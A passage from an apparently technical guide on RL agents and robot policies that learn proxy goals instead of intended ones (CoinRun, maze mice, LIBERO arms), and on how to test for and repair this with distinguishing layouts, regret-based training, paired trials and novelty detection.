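One possible reason for the difference is that a near miss loses more reward in CoinRun than in the maze. A CoinRun agent that jumps over the coin and keeps running right loses the whole reward, whereas a mouse that heads for the corner and finds the cheese two squares away may only need two more steps, so going to the corner first remains a good strategy. The two studies also used different algorithms, and neither tested this explanation. If this explanation is right, moving a charger by a metre within the same corridor will do little to stop a robot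 from always turning left, so the generator should sometimes put the charger in another corridor.

### Other things that can stand in for the goal

The right-hand end of a CoinRun level has several features that an agent could learn to follow, including the wall beside the coin. To find out which one mattered, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through it and kept going right, so it had learned to move right rather than to go to the wall.

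The network that predicts future returns during training had learned something different from the policy. Its predictions were highest just before the agent reached the wall, and a coin's presence had no discernible effect on them. A designer therefore can't rely on that network to find out what a policy is pursuing.

Appearance can cause the same problem even when the goal moves. In another maze, the mouse trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the mouse went for the gem in 89% of 102 attempts. Training had not determined whether the goal was "yellow" or "line", because the two always appeared together. Neither choice is wrong, so the designer has to decide which one they intend and build training mazes where the two appear separately.

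A proxy can also be a step toward the goal. In a maze with keys and chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the mouse only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the mouse went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them.

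Short training episodes can leave out the situations that distinguish two goals. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased it and shields destroyed the monsters. The training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present throughout. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and got fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed this, because the agent then met situations without monsters. A delivery robot whose training episodes all end at the first delivery likewise gets no practice at deciding where to go next.

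### A loss too small to see in training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned these observations into a theory. They classify each layout by comparing the proxy goal with the intended one:

- A layout is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. A charger at the end of the left corridor is an example.
- A layout is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return for the intended goal. If the charger is on the right and a robot could earn 0.9 by driving there, a robot that goes left and stays there earns 0, so the layout is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.9.

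The definition says "some policy" because a policy that follows the proxy can still reach the goal by accident, as the CoinRun agents did.

Suppose a share α of training layouts is C-distinguishing, the rest are non-distinguishing, and returns run from 0 to 1. By the argument given at the start, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere then loses at most α in average return. Training that stops within ε of the best average could therefore end with this policy if α is no larger than ε. By the theorem, if C-distinguishing layouts make up a share β of deployment, some such policy loses more than β · C there.

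For example, suppose the charger is on the right in 0.5% of training layouts and the best policy succeeds in 95% of episodes overall. A robot that ignores the charger and always goes left loses at most 0.005 in average return, so it succeeds in at least 94.5% of episodes. An estimate of the success rate from 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, which is larger than that loss. Even a perfectly accurate curve would level off at 94.5% and would not show that another policy could reach 95%. In a building where half the chargers are on the right and C is 0.9, the same robot could lose more than 0.45.

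A separate curve for the distinguishing layouts would show the fault at once. The robot would score about 0 on those layouts, while a robot that looks for the charger would score close to the best possible return.

The theorem shows that a policy with this fault can survive training, but not that it will. According to figures from Armstrong and colleagues, a CoinRun agent that runs right still collects about 59% of displaced coins. Moving the coin in 2% of levels would then reduce its return by at most 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%. That loss was apparently enough to change what most of the agents in the earlier experiment learned. The loss needed depends on the task and the network, which the theorem doesn't model.

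### What minimising the worst regret guarantees

The second theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues concerns training that minimises worst-case regret instead of maximising average return. If such training comes within ε of its optimum, the policy's return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, however rare distinguishing layouts were in training.

The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole layout. Some policy is then the best possible in every layout at once, and its regret is zero everywhere. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has

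Regret(deployment) ≤ worst-case regret ≤ ε

The share α does not appear in this bound. If a robot ignores a charger on the right and misses a return of 0.9, its worst-case regret is at least 0.9, even if only one layout in a million has a charger there. If the program that chooses the layouts only comes within δ of the highest regret it could cause, the bound becomes ε + δ.

The guarantee is weaker if the robot cannot see everything it needs. At the junction where the charger is out of sight, minimising worst-case regret makes the robot search in a random order, as explained earlier. If the charger is on the left 95% of the time, the robot then drives 9 metres farther on average than if it went left first. The theorem's version for partly hidden layouts loosens the bound by exactly this amount.

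The theorem therefore suits cases where the robot can see the charger but ignores it, and it has the same limits as the earlier guarantee for regret-based training.

### Three grid worlds

To test practical methods, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games in which a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze that it can see in full. A program placed the walls at random, and the researchers varied the share of distinguishing layouts from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The table's last column shows roughly what share domain randomisation needed before the mouse reliably pursued the intended goal.

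| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Usual layout | Distinguishing layout | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

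Even a 1% share can provide a lot of practice. Training in Cheese in the Corner lasted 200 million steps, with at most 128 steps per episode, so it included at least 1.5 million episodes, about 15,000 of which had the cheese in a random place. The mouse still ignored displaced cheese. It could find its way around, since it did well in ordinary layouts and often reached the corner in the distinguishing ones.

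The dish experiment shows that the threshold depends on what the policy observes. The mouse received the maze as a stack of grids, each marking one kind of thing. The team marked the dish in six identical grids and the cheese in only one, which made the dish more prominent in the input. When they used only one grid for the dish too, domain randomisation worked fairly well even with small shares of distinguishing layouts. A robot with a camera might likewise need more exceptions if its charger always stands below a large, bright sign.

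Longer training helped domain randomisation a little. When the cheese and dish were apart in 0.1% of layouts, it gradually stopped producing the fault as training continued past 200 million steps. When they were apart less often, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

In most cases the regret-based methods, robust replay and ACCEL, needed fewer distinguishing layouts. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced mice that pursued the cheese when 1% of the generator's layouts were distinguishing. A mouse that ignores displaced cheese has high regret on those layouts, so the program repeats them far more often than the generator would produce them.

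ACCEL did best of all when the team calculated regret exactly, by solving every maze. It then worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing layouts they tested. But it could not create such layouts when the generator produced none, because its edits changed only the walls and the positions of the mouse and other objects, without separating the cheese from its cue. When the team also allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL worked even if the original generator never produced a distinguishing layout.

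### Regret estimates in Keys and Chests

Exact regret is rarely available outside such small mazes. As a practical estimate, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a variant of maximum Monte Carlo, which subtracts the policy's current average return in a layout from its best return there so far. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse in Keys and Chests than plain domain randomisation.

The estimate is accurate only if the policy's best attempt is close to optimal. Suppose a maze has ten keys and three chests, worth nearly 3 points in total, and the mouse has never opened more than one chest. If it averages 0.8 points, the estimated regret is 0.2, while the true regret is about 2.2. With ten chests, the mouse opens several by accident and the estimate is more accurate. The program can therefore select the ordinary mazes more often, and ACCEL's edits then add more of them to the store.

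Scoring layouts by learnability, p · (1 − p), where p is the success rate, could have a similar weakness. Learnability seemed better than estimated regret for teaching robots to get through mazes, but a robot that always drives left never reaches a charger on the right. Its success rate in such layouts is zero, so their learnability is also zero and the program discards them. Displaced coins in CoinRun would be less of a problem, because a success rate of 59% gives a learnability of 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. These predictions are only calculations, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability in connection with proxy goals. Until someone does, a designer who uses learnability should reserve a fixed share of training for layouts that distinguish the goal from its usual location.

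Selecting layouts for low return fails because it favours impossible ones. When the team tried it in Cheese in the Corner, in most runs about 80% of the stored layouts had no route to the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary layouts. The policies did badly even with the cheese in its usual place.

### What the designer has to supply

These remedies all assume that the designer can produce layouts that distinguish the goal from its location. This is easy in a generated maze but harder in a scanned building, where the charger is part of the scan and someone has to cut it out and insert it elsewhere. Maksymets and colleagues avoided this by adding new objects to their scans and making those the goals.

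The reward must also be correct in the new layouts. Suppose the simulator gives the reward when the robot comes within 20 centimetres of fixed coordinates, and a programmer moves the visible charger but forgets to update the coordinates. Training will reward the robot for ignoring the charger, and adding more of these layouts will make the fault worse. Regret-based selection would choose these layouts whenever the robot drives to the charger's new position.

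Armstrong and colleagues tried to train an agent without using rewards from the new layouts. Their algorithm, ACE, used unlabelled images from 50 levels with displaced coins to propose two possible goals, in effect reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin. A person picked the correct one by comparing two images, and the agent trained further with the algorithm's estimate of the reward for that goal. It then collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. The authors work partly for the company that owns the algorithm and don't disclose how it works, so outsiders can't easily check the result. But asking a person to choose between possible goals could be useful where nobody can program the reward reliably.

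None of these experiments used a physical robot. The thresholds of 1%, 2% and 10% come from two-dimensional games, most of which show the whole layout, so designers should treat them as starting points for trials.

### A procedure for separating the goal from its cues

A cue here means any feature that accompanies the goal in training without being part of what the designer wants. The following steps combine the checks from these experiments. For the charger, they might go as follows:

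1. **List the candidates.** Generate a few thousand layouts and record everything about the charger that a robot could use: its coordinates, its direction and distance from the start, the nearest corner or wall, the type of room, its colour and the objects beside it. Record when in the episode the robot usually reaches it too, and what has always happened before then.
2. **Follow each cue with a script.** For every feature that has the same value in most layouts, write a simple program that follows it and ignores the charger. If "always drive to the end of the left corridor" earns nearly as much as the shortest route to the charger, a policy could learn it in place of the goal. This takes no training, so a designer can do it before spending any computing time.
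3. **Decide what counts as the goal.** If the robot should use any charger, vary the charger's shape and colour. If it should use only the green one, add chargers in other colours that earn nothing. The mouse with the yellow gem shows what can happen if nobody makes this decision.
4. **Vary the cues independently.** Place the charger without regard to its usual corridor, and sometimes leave an empty charging bay where it used to be. If a sign hangs above the charger, move the sign separately, because otherwise the robot can learn to follow the sign.
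5. **Set the share of exceptions.** For a charger in plain view, breaking each cue in at least 10% of layouts is a reasonable start, since a robot that can see the charger loses nothing by learning to look for it. If the charger is hidden, its position also teaches the robot where to search first, and the true odds matter.
6. **Test the reward.** Run one script that drives to the displaced charger and another that drives to its usual place. Only the first should earn the reward. Check also that a route to the charger exists.
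7. **Watch the exceptions separately.** During training, plot the return in layouts where each cue fails, along with how often the robot goes to the cue instead. A low return with few visits to the cue suggests that the robot can't cope with the layout, and adding more displaced chargers may not be the right remedy.

Step 4 calls for separate random draws because a single draw can let a robot succeed in training without always looking for the charger. Suppose the left corridor is usually tiled, and one draw decides whether the tiles and the charger both stay there or both move elsewhere. A robot could learn to go left whenever the left corridor is tiled and to look for the charger only when that corridor is untiled. It would perform perfectly in training but fail in a building with tiles on the left and a charger on the right. With separate draws, the generator also produces that combination.

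Most layouts stay close to normal when the exceptions are independent. If the program independently breaks each of three cues in 10% of layouts, all three hold in 0.9³, or about 73%, of layouts, and exactly one fails in another 24%. For each cue, the robot regularly practices in layouts where only that cue fails, and the designer can see from the separate curves which cue the robot still follows.

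A designer can check a finished policy in more detail by moving only the goal and keeping the walls and starting point fixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with 122 cheese positions in one maze and coloured each square by the mouse's return when the cheese was there. The maps showed blind spots where some policies missed the cheese, although they found it elsewhere. An average over random layouts would have hidden these blind spots, which the designer can use to decide where to put more goals in the next round of training.

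## Testing a policy for dependence on its training layouts, and repairing it

A designer can run four kinds of test on a finished policy. One is to move the cheese around a single maze while keeping the walls and start fixed. The table lists the tests roughly in order of increasing effort.

| Test | Fault it can detect | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New layouts from the training generator | Memorised layouts | Reliance on the generator's rules |
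| Layouts from a generator never used in training | Reliance on some rule of the training generator | Rules that both generators share |
| Pairs of layouts that differ in one thing | Reliance on that thing | Everything the designer did not think of moving |
| Physical trials | Reliance on something the simulator gets wrong | Rare failures, and buildings unlike the test site |

A low score on a generator that wasn't used in training can also mean that its layouts are harder. The designer therefore needs a reference score, either from a policy trained on that generator or from a conventional planner. In the Fraunhofer experiments, the policy trained only on mazes solved most of them, so difficulty alone cannot explain why the policy trained only on scattered obstacles solved hardly any.

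The test generator also can't be used to choose between versions of a policy. If a designer tries twenty versions and keeps the one that does best on the test generator, that score is probably too high, and a fair estimate requires another unused generator.

A paired test runs the policy twice from the same start with the same random seed, once in the original layout and once with one change, such as a moved charger. If success drops, the moved charger is the likely cause, because nothing else changed. The designer should first move one thing at a time and then several together, since a policy may succeed with each change alone but fail when they are combined.

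### Collisions, timeouts and arrivals at the wrong place

A failed run is more informative if the designer records how it ended. A collision suggests that the policy cannot handle the obstacle or detects it too late. A timeout can mean that the robot is lost, is circling its goal, or is waiting for a gap that never opens, so someone has to look at its path to tell which. A robot that drives smoothly to the goal's usual place and stops there has probably learned a proxy goal. To find such cases automatically, a program can log the robot's final distance from the goal and from the goal's usual place.

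Measuring the time until failure also helps, because policies with similar success rates can behave very differently. In the simulated obstacle courses of Xu and colleagues, the basic policy succeeded in 65% of attempts, and a policy that planned ahead with a learned model of the robot's motion succeeded in 70%. When they failed, the basic policy lasted 8 seconds on average and the planning policy almost 56, out of a limit of 80. The planning policy was more cautious, and also took more than three times as long when it succeeded.

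Successful runs can also reveal problems with a policy. Jestel and colleagues divided the distance the robot drove by the length of the planned route. The ratio was 1.07 to 1.08 for policies that received route directions and 1.23 to 1.28 for those that did not, so the policies without directions took detours even when they arrived.

Recording failures by type also shows how a repair changed them. Across the four kinds of map, the scattered-obstacle specialist collided in 49.2% of attempts and timed out in 0.1%. The policy trained on all four generators collided in 2.2% and timed out in 6.2%. In most of its remaining failures, the robot ran out of time without finding the way, so more practice at avoiding walls would help little.

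### Robot arms that reached for the old position

The largest paired tests so far have used simulated robot arms. LIBERO is a popular benchmark of tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Its training data contain 50 human demonstrations of each task, all in almost the same layout. The standard test repeats the training tasks with barely visible shifts in the objects' positions. Most models tested on LIBERO are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, as Pi 0.5 did with the banana.

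Even a tiny network can do well on LIBERO. The policies in *MINERVA* (2026) have fewer than five million parameters and receive a task number instead of an instruction. They succeed about 95% of the time on the original LIBERO tasks, but 46% to 56% of the time on altered versions.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA, Pi 0 and Pi 0.5 after changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings, one at a time. They ran 50 episodes per task. All three models had scored above 90% on the standard tasks, but their success rates nearly collapsed when the positions or the task changed. The arms typically moved to where the object had been in training. When the researchers removed the salad dressing, the arm still closed its gripper at the usual spot, and when they put a can of soup there, it picked up the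 soup. It made almost the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. The paper doesn't count how often these behaviors occurred, but the success rates support the same conclusion.

*Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) gives success rates for each of LIBERO's four sets of ten tasks. The first four columns show the rates when objects have swapped places, and the last shows the average over the four sets when the task changes. The paper introduces VPP2, and the figures for the other policies come from an earlier comparison.

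| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi 0 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MolmoAct | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| X-VLA | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 6.8% |
| AtomVLA | 16% | 10% | 2% | 1% | 5.3% |
| Pi 0.5 | 20% | 17% | 38% | 8% | 1.3% |
| VPP2 | 54% | 58% | 37% | 20% | 47.8% |

The results for new tasks are open to dispute because, as Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA*, they depend on which instruction the model receives. If the task changes but the instruction still describes the old one, the model has no information about what to do. On the public leaderboard, Pi 0.5 averages 1% on new tasks. In an independent test that took the instruction from the altered task's own file, it averaged 26%, which is still a steep fall from over 90%. The position results do not have this problem, because the instruction stays the same.

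Overall averages on LIBERO-PRO are hard to interpret because they give equal weight to tests where only the colours or the wording change, and a policy that replays its training movements can still pass those. OpenVLA scores 52% overall on the leaderboard but solves none of the tests with changed positions or tasks. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports an average of 51% over four kinds of change, compared with 53% for Pi 0.5, but policies with such close averages could rely on very different things. A designer should ask for the position and task scores separately.

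Later models do much better. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports an average of 62.1% over four kinds of change for a model trained only on LIBERO's own tasks. RageVLA, which was trained on rearranged scenes, reaches 72% over all five kinds and 55% over positions and tasks. In *ASPIRE* (2026), a language model instead writes a program for each task. On new tasks, this system succeeded in 95% of attempts in the Object set but 45% in the Goal set, where it never opened the middle drawer.

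### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

In *LIBERO-Plus*, published at about the same time, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Standard | Camera | Start pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
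| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| The same, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| The same, one model for all sets | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| Pi 0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Pi 0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
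| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |

Moving the outside camera or starting the arm in a different pose hurt performance the most. A camera on the wrist helped because its view of the gripper and the object stays much the same when the outside camera moves.

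Pi 0 succeeded in 70% of the LIBERO-Plus tests with a changed layout, but in practically none of the LIBERO-PRO tests where objects swapped places. The two benchmarks change the layout in different ways. Some of the LIBERO-Plus layout tests only add objects unrelated to the task, which barely affected Pi 0 and several other models. Success fell much further when the target moved. The 70% is an average over both kinds of test, so a designer should check which objects a benchmark moves before relying on its score.

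Good results on reworded instructions were also misleading. Fei and colleagues suspected that OpenVLA-OFT succeeded with new wording because it didn't use the instructions, so they removed them. Its success rate on the Object set hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. If a policy seems unaffected by a change in an input, a designer can check whether the policy uses that input by removing it, or by changing it so that the right action changes too.

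Fei and colleagues also applied changes in pairs, with 2,000 trials for each pair. If two changes acted independently and each reduced successes to 80% of the original number, together they would reduce them to 64%. The pairs they tested consistently left fewer successes than this calculation predicts. Separate tests therefore overestimate how well a policy will do in a building where the lighting, the furniture and the camera mount all differ from training.

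Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for ABot-M0, which scored 96.8% on the standard tasks and had no extra training for the altered ones. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 66.0% for changed starting poses, better than any model in the table. Its policy expresses movements relative to a local frame derived from what it sees, rather than in fixed room coordinates.

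The scores in *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) and *MiniWAM* (2026) may not measure quite the same thing. According to *SimpleMemVLA*, the official test program adds a label such as "table 1" to the instruction in every category except rewording. *SimpleMemVLA* passes these labels to its model, which then has to handle words that were not in its training data, while *MiniWAM* removes them first.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, extended the tests to faults in the robot itself, such as delayed commands and errors in its estimate of the gripper's position. They compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task and seed, across seven models and 93,800 runs. Success rates were 79% to 97% without alterations and 40% to 63% with them. Scores on the standard test poorly predicted which models would do best under the alterations. AVA-VLA and CogACT scored 95% and 94% on the standard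 test, but 50% and 58% under the alterations.

### From simulation to physical courses

The BARN Challenge is a yearly competition in which robots drive through tight obstacle courses. Teams qualify in simulation and then compete on physical courses. At the first challenge, held at a robotics conference in 2022, three of the five teams reached the physical finals. The organisers concluded that the problem was far from solved, although it had looked simple even to specialists. Xu and colleagues likewise take the results as a sign that experienced roboticists underestimate how hard such courses are for real robots.

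Their physical trials show how misleading a simulated ranking can be. They ran each system three times on each of three courses, one of them 30 metres long.

| System | Simulation | Two shorter courses | Long course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic policy, 50 training maps | 65% | 2 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Policy with short memory, 50 maps | 68% | 5 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
| Policy that plans ahead, 50 maps | 70% | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
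| Conventional planner | 82% | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 |

The first three systems scored within 5 points of each other in simulation, but on the robot the policy with memory succeeded seven times and the basic policy twice. Xu and colleagues suggest that a real robot's movements are less predictable, so a record of the last few steps is more useful there. The policy that planned ahead succeeded in every trial on the two shorter courses and failed only after those. Repeated trials on one course are a poor guide to performance on the next, so it is better to spread a limited number of trials over many layouts.

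### How many trials are enough

Few physical studies run enough trials to separate policies of similar quality. To compare true success rates p₁ and p₂, each policy needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For success rates of 90% and 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 trials per policy. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

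In a home, Lan and colleagues' robot found its target in nine of 12 attempts when trained on NaviScale's maps and in seven of 12 when trained on the original data. If the two policies were equally good, 16 successes in 24 attempts would split at least this unevenly two times in three. In an office, the results were 12 of 20 and 8 of 20. The combined totals are 21 and 15 successes in 32 attempts each, and equally good policies would differ by at least this much about one time in five. The physical trials are therefore too few to show whether NaviScale helps. If the true success rates were 75% and 58%, as in the home trials, detecting the difference would take about 120 attempts per policy.

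Running both policies in the same layouts reduces the number of trials. Layouts where both succeed or both fail say nothing about which is better. If one policy alone succeeds in b layouts and the other alone in c, a designer can calculate

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and treat a value above about 2, or below −2, as unlikely to be chance, provided that b + c is not very small. Suppose the better policy alone solves 12% of layouts and the worse one alone solves 2%. Detecting this 10-point difference takes about 108 layouts, and so 108 trials per policy instead of 200.

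Simulation studies already report such counts. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) tested a new training method on two models. Under camera changes, the new version of the first model succeeded in 71 tasks where the old version failed, and the old version succeeded in 9 where the new one failed (z = 6.9). For the second model, the counts were 31 and 28 (z = 0.4). The method clearly helped the first model with camera changes, but there is no sign that it helped the second.

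Paired counts also show how many tests a policy newly fails after an improvement. In *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), further training raised the number of successes on LIBERO-Plus by 548 out of 10,030, or about 5 percentage points. The new version solved 1,547 tests that the old one had failed, but it also failed 999 that the old one had solved. Someone who relied on one of those 999 would be worse off, so a designer should repeat the old tests after every repair.

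A robot that fails 10% of the time has a 4% chance (0.9^30) of completing 30 trials without a failure. With 95% confidence, 30 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%. This limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of trials. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 trials without a failure, and even then the result holds only for layouts like those in the trials.

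### Adding the missing layouts

If the tests show a behavior that depends on the generator, the easiest repair is usually to change the generator and train again. This may take only a few lines of code for a driving robot, but for an arm that learns from human demonstrations, someone would have to record new ones unless a program can adapt the existing ones.

Singh and Kanjilal adapted LIBERO's demonstrations in this way:

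1. A program cuts each demonstration into phases, such as reaching for a bowl or placing it on a plate, and notes which object each phase concerns.
2. It moves and turns the objects and fixtures at random, usually anywhere within the arm's reach.
3. It moves the recorded path of the gripper along with the object. If T is the object's old pose (its position and orientation), T′ its new pose and G the gripper's old pose, the gripper's new pose is T′ · T⁻¹ · G, which keeps the gripper in the same place relative to the object.
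4. It joins the phases with simple connecting movements, runs the result in the simulator, and keeps it only if the task succeeds.

This produced 132,610 training examples. The pair also gave the policy a list of the objects in view and their positions, which a separate network estimates from the camera image. To test whether the policy used the list, they shuffled the positions in it and left the images unchanged. Success in the Object set fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. When they moved the target object by 28 centimetres and kept the list accurate, the policy still succeeded in 86.5% of episodes. Each figure comes from 200 episodes. The policy evidently goes to the position given in the list, so it would go to the wrong place if that position were wrong.

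Both researchers work for the company that owns the model, and they trained it with only one random seed. The model also has a narrow prior, because the program never changed the colours or textures of objects. One of the policy's weakest results is for objects with a new appearance in the Long set. The check in step 4 may narrow the prior further, because it discards every layout where the old grasp no longer works, and these are the layouts from which the arm would learn a new grasp.

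Fei and colleagues tried a similar repair by training OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 examples with altered scenes. Its overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. For changed starting poses, the score rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, so more examples do not fix every weakness. The same automated system produced the training examples and the tests, so the gain may be smaller for kinds of change it does not produce.

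### Training on a scan of the deployment site

A team that knows where its robot will work can base the training layouts on that place. Phone2Proc (Deitke et al., 2022) starts from a phone scan that takes about ten minutes. A generator related to ProcTHOR then produces many variants of the scanned rooms, keeping the walls and large furniture in place while varying small objects, materials and lighting. In more than 200 physical trials of object search in homes, offices and other rooms, policies trained this way succeeded 70.7% of the time, compared with 34.7% for policies trained without the scan.

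This effect is large, and there were enough trials to make chance an unlikely explanation. The repair works by giving the policy a narrower prior that is correct for this home. Every variant has the same walls, so a policy may learn where the kitchen is and have no reason to look for it. If the owner moved house or knocked down a wall, somebody would have to scan the new layout and train the policy again. A policy that Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues trained in a scanned supermarket did far worse in a flat, which illustrates the risk. However, Phone2Proc provides more variation than a plain scan would, and its policies coped well when people moved about or rearranged objects.

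A visit and a training run for every home may cost too much for a product that will work in thousands of them. Depending on the building's layout is acceptable for a robot that will spend years in one warehouse, as long as the operator knows about the dependence and repeats the paired tests after every rebuild.

### Adaptation during use

A policy can also adjust to its surroundings while it works, without any change to its network's weights. Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Kumar and others published in 2021 for four-legged robots, works in three stages:

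1. In simulation, a walking policy trains with access to hidden facts such as the robot's load, the friction of the ground and the strength of the motors. A small network compresses these facts into a short list of numbers.
2. A second network learns to estimate the same numbers from the robot's last half second of movements and commands.
3. On the physical robot, where nobody knows the hidden facts, the walking policy uses these estimates, which are updated ten times a second.

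If the robot steps onto a slippery surface, the commands move its legs differently than usual, and the estimate changes within a fraction of a second. In the trials, the physical robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without a failure. It got down a flight of steps on a hiking trail in 70% of attempts, although training had included no stairs. A team that included Kumar later used the same approach to turn objects in a robot hand.

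The method needs no new training run for each site, but the simulator has to vary the hidden quantity, and that quantity has to affect the robot's movement soon. A slippery floor meets both conditions, but a charger that has moved to the other corridor does not, because nothing in the robot's last half second of movement depends on it. For layouts, the nearest equivalent is a policy with a longer memory, like the one that left a dead end and did not return. But more memory is not always better. In the simulated courses of Xu and colleagues, the policy with a four-step memory succeeded 68% of the time, and one with an eight-step memory succeeded 46%.

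The policy has practised only with the estimates that occur in its training range, so that range becomes the new prior. A load far heavier than any in training may produce a useless estimate, and the robot will still act on it.

### Detecting an unfamiliar layout

The last option is to leave the policy as it is and have the robot detect when a scene is unfamiliar. Richter and Roy described such a system in 2017. A network learned to compress and reconstruct the camera images from training. It reconstructed familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error indicated an unfamiliar scene. When the error was large, the robot switched from its learned policy to a slower, more cautious way of driving. In familiar places, it drove about 50% faster than with the cautious method alone.

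One way to set the alarm's error threshold is to record the largest error in each of 199 ordinary episodes and use the tenth highest of these values. The chance of a false alarm in a new episode of the same kind is then at most 10 in 200, or 5%. Measuring how many unfamiliar layouts the robot will miss requires separate tests with layouts known to be unfamiliar, such as those from the unused generator.

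If unfamiliar layouts are rare, even a good detector's alarms will mostly be false. Suppose 20 in 1,000 episodes take place in an unfamiliar layout and the detector detects 16 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it goes off in 49 of the 980 ordinary episodes, so about three out of four alarms are false. This matters little if an alarm only slows the robot down, but if each one calls a person, the staff may start to ignore them. Retraining the detector on the scenes that caused false alarms would reduce their number, but the detector would then treat any faulty scene included by mistake as familiar.

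A detector of this kind is also likely to miss the fault that makes a success rate most misleading. A robot that always turns left for its charger sees the same left corridor as in training, and the missing charger is almost the only change in the image. It works better to have a separate program look for a charger in the camera image before the robot reports that it has arrived. If the program finds none, it sends the robot to search elsewhere or calls for help. The arm that closed its gripper on empty air could use the same kind of check to look for the salad dressing before reaching for it.
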